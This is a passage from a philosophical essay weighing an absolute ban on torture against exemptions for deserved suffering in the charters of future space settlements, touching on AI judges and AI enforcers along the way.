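Distance would make a trial by outside judges hard to run. Kolber's conditions for a just trial include a lawyer, lawfully obtained evidence and a proper chance to appeal. An appeal to another galaxy could take millions of years, so the judges would have to live in the settlement or be AI systems that travelled with the settlers. Human judges who had lived there for centuries might no longer count as outsiders. An AI judge could be more reliable, but that would depend on who built it and who could alter it.

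The ceiling is also not fully secure. The criminologist Norval Morris thought that desert should only set the upper and lower limits of a sentence. He approved of a judge who in 1958 gave nine white men four years each for what seem to have been racist attacks in London. The sentence was openly meant as a deterrent and was at least double the usual one, but it was below the legal maximum. Kolber asks why we should trust a legislature to set such limits in the right place. A legislature can also move them. Proportionality sets no ceiling, so anyone who wanted a heavier penalty for a million killings than for a thousand could appeal to desert.

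This exemption also would not satisfy the people most likely to demand one. Someone who thinks the commandant deserves to suffer forever will not be content with a week. The drafters would have accepted torture in principle, and trained people to carry it out, without settling the dispute. The fanaticism essay adds that fanatics tend to make less credible promises than threats, because they think their opponents are evil. So other settlements would have reason to doubt a promise to stop at the limit.

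#### An absolute ban

An absolute ban does best against the five dangers because it forbids the same acts whether or not the victim is guilty. A settlement can call heresy the worst of crimes, or make a million guilty copies, and it still may not torture anyone.

The ban's scope still depends on how the drafters define "deliberately", "extreme" and "involuntary", and some borderline cases will always remain. The ban makes no exception for suffering that is said to be deserved, but it covers only extreme suffering, which might not include a birching like Anthony Tyrer's.

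Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Forethought suggests that its AI enforcers could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted permanently out of contact, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to others. It concedes that this would not prevent suffering within a galaxy. A ban on cruelty would therefore need enforcement for as long as anyone lived in a galaxy, which would burden privacy and self-government throughout. Enforcers would also have to detect a single prisoner in a basement, or on a computer, which is much harder than detecting a fleet of probes.

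The enforcers could be faulty. If they were all identical, one flaw could affect every settlement. Forethought suggests using several different designs, but notes that this makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. The risk of faulty enforcers is a strong argument for delaying settlement until people understand such systems much better. It doesn't favour an exemption, because outside judges and a ceiling would need reliable enforcement too.

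If some people deserve agony, an absolute ban would also make the injustice of sparing them permanent. Kolber's argument is a reason to accept this risk but does not remove it.

### Whether an absolute ban is fair

Someone who believes that some people deserve agony can fairly complain that an absolute ban enforces one side of a moral dispute. He thinks somebody must torture the commandant, and the people who wrote the ban think that would be wrong. No rule would be neutral, since letting the settlement decide would impose its morality on its convicts, many of whom never accepted it. But that doesn't fully answer the complaint, because he may still feel that the charter protects everyone's deepest convictions except his.

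The fanaticism essay proposes restricting acts that other outlooks find extremely bad, such as gratuitously burning holy books. This would make the arrangement more equal. The restriction could also cover digging up a sacred grave for fun or simulating a prophet to mock him. Most people would lose almost nothing by giving up such acts, and believers would gain protection for things they care about enormously. The ban on cruelty would then be one of several restraints that people with different outlooks accept for each other's sake.

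This suggestion needs a limit, because some outlooks condemn a great deal. The essay mentions fundamentalists who object to divorce, music, most books and the Smurfs. If a sincere objection were enough to forbid something, almost nothing would be allowed. The word "gratuitously" helps, since a musician has a much better reason to play than a vandal has to burn scripture. But somebody with moral views of their own would still have to judge which reasons were strong enough, so the arrangement would be fairer than a ban on cruelty alone but not neutral.

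The drafters could also partly satisfy a retributivist who counts a mass murderer's comfort among the extremely bad things. They could forbid settlements from sheltering or rewarding mass murderers, and require them to stand trial and, if convicted, go to prison. This would also satisfy many people who object to the rapist's life on his island. The remaining disagreement would be about agony itself.

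A believer who knows that the commandant is not in agony may be deeply distressed, but he keeps his freedom, his faith and his community, while a person under torture loses nearly everything that makes life bearable. The believer can consistently answer that justice matters more than either side's feelings, but he would then need to be very sure of what justice requires.

He also has a selfish reason to accept the ban. Creeds divide and change, so over thousands of years his descendants may become heretics to whoever rules them. A ban without exceptions would protect them too. This argument will not persuade someone certain that his creed will always rule.
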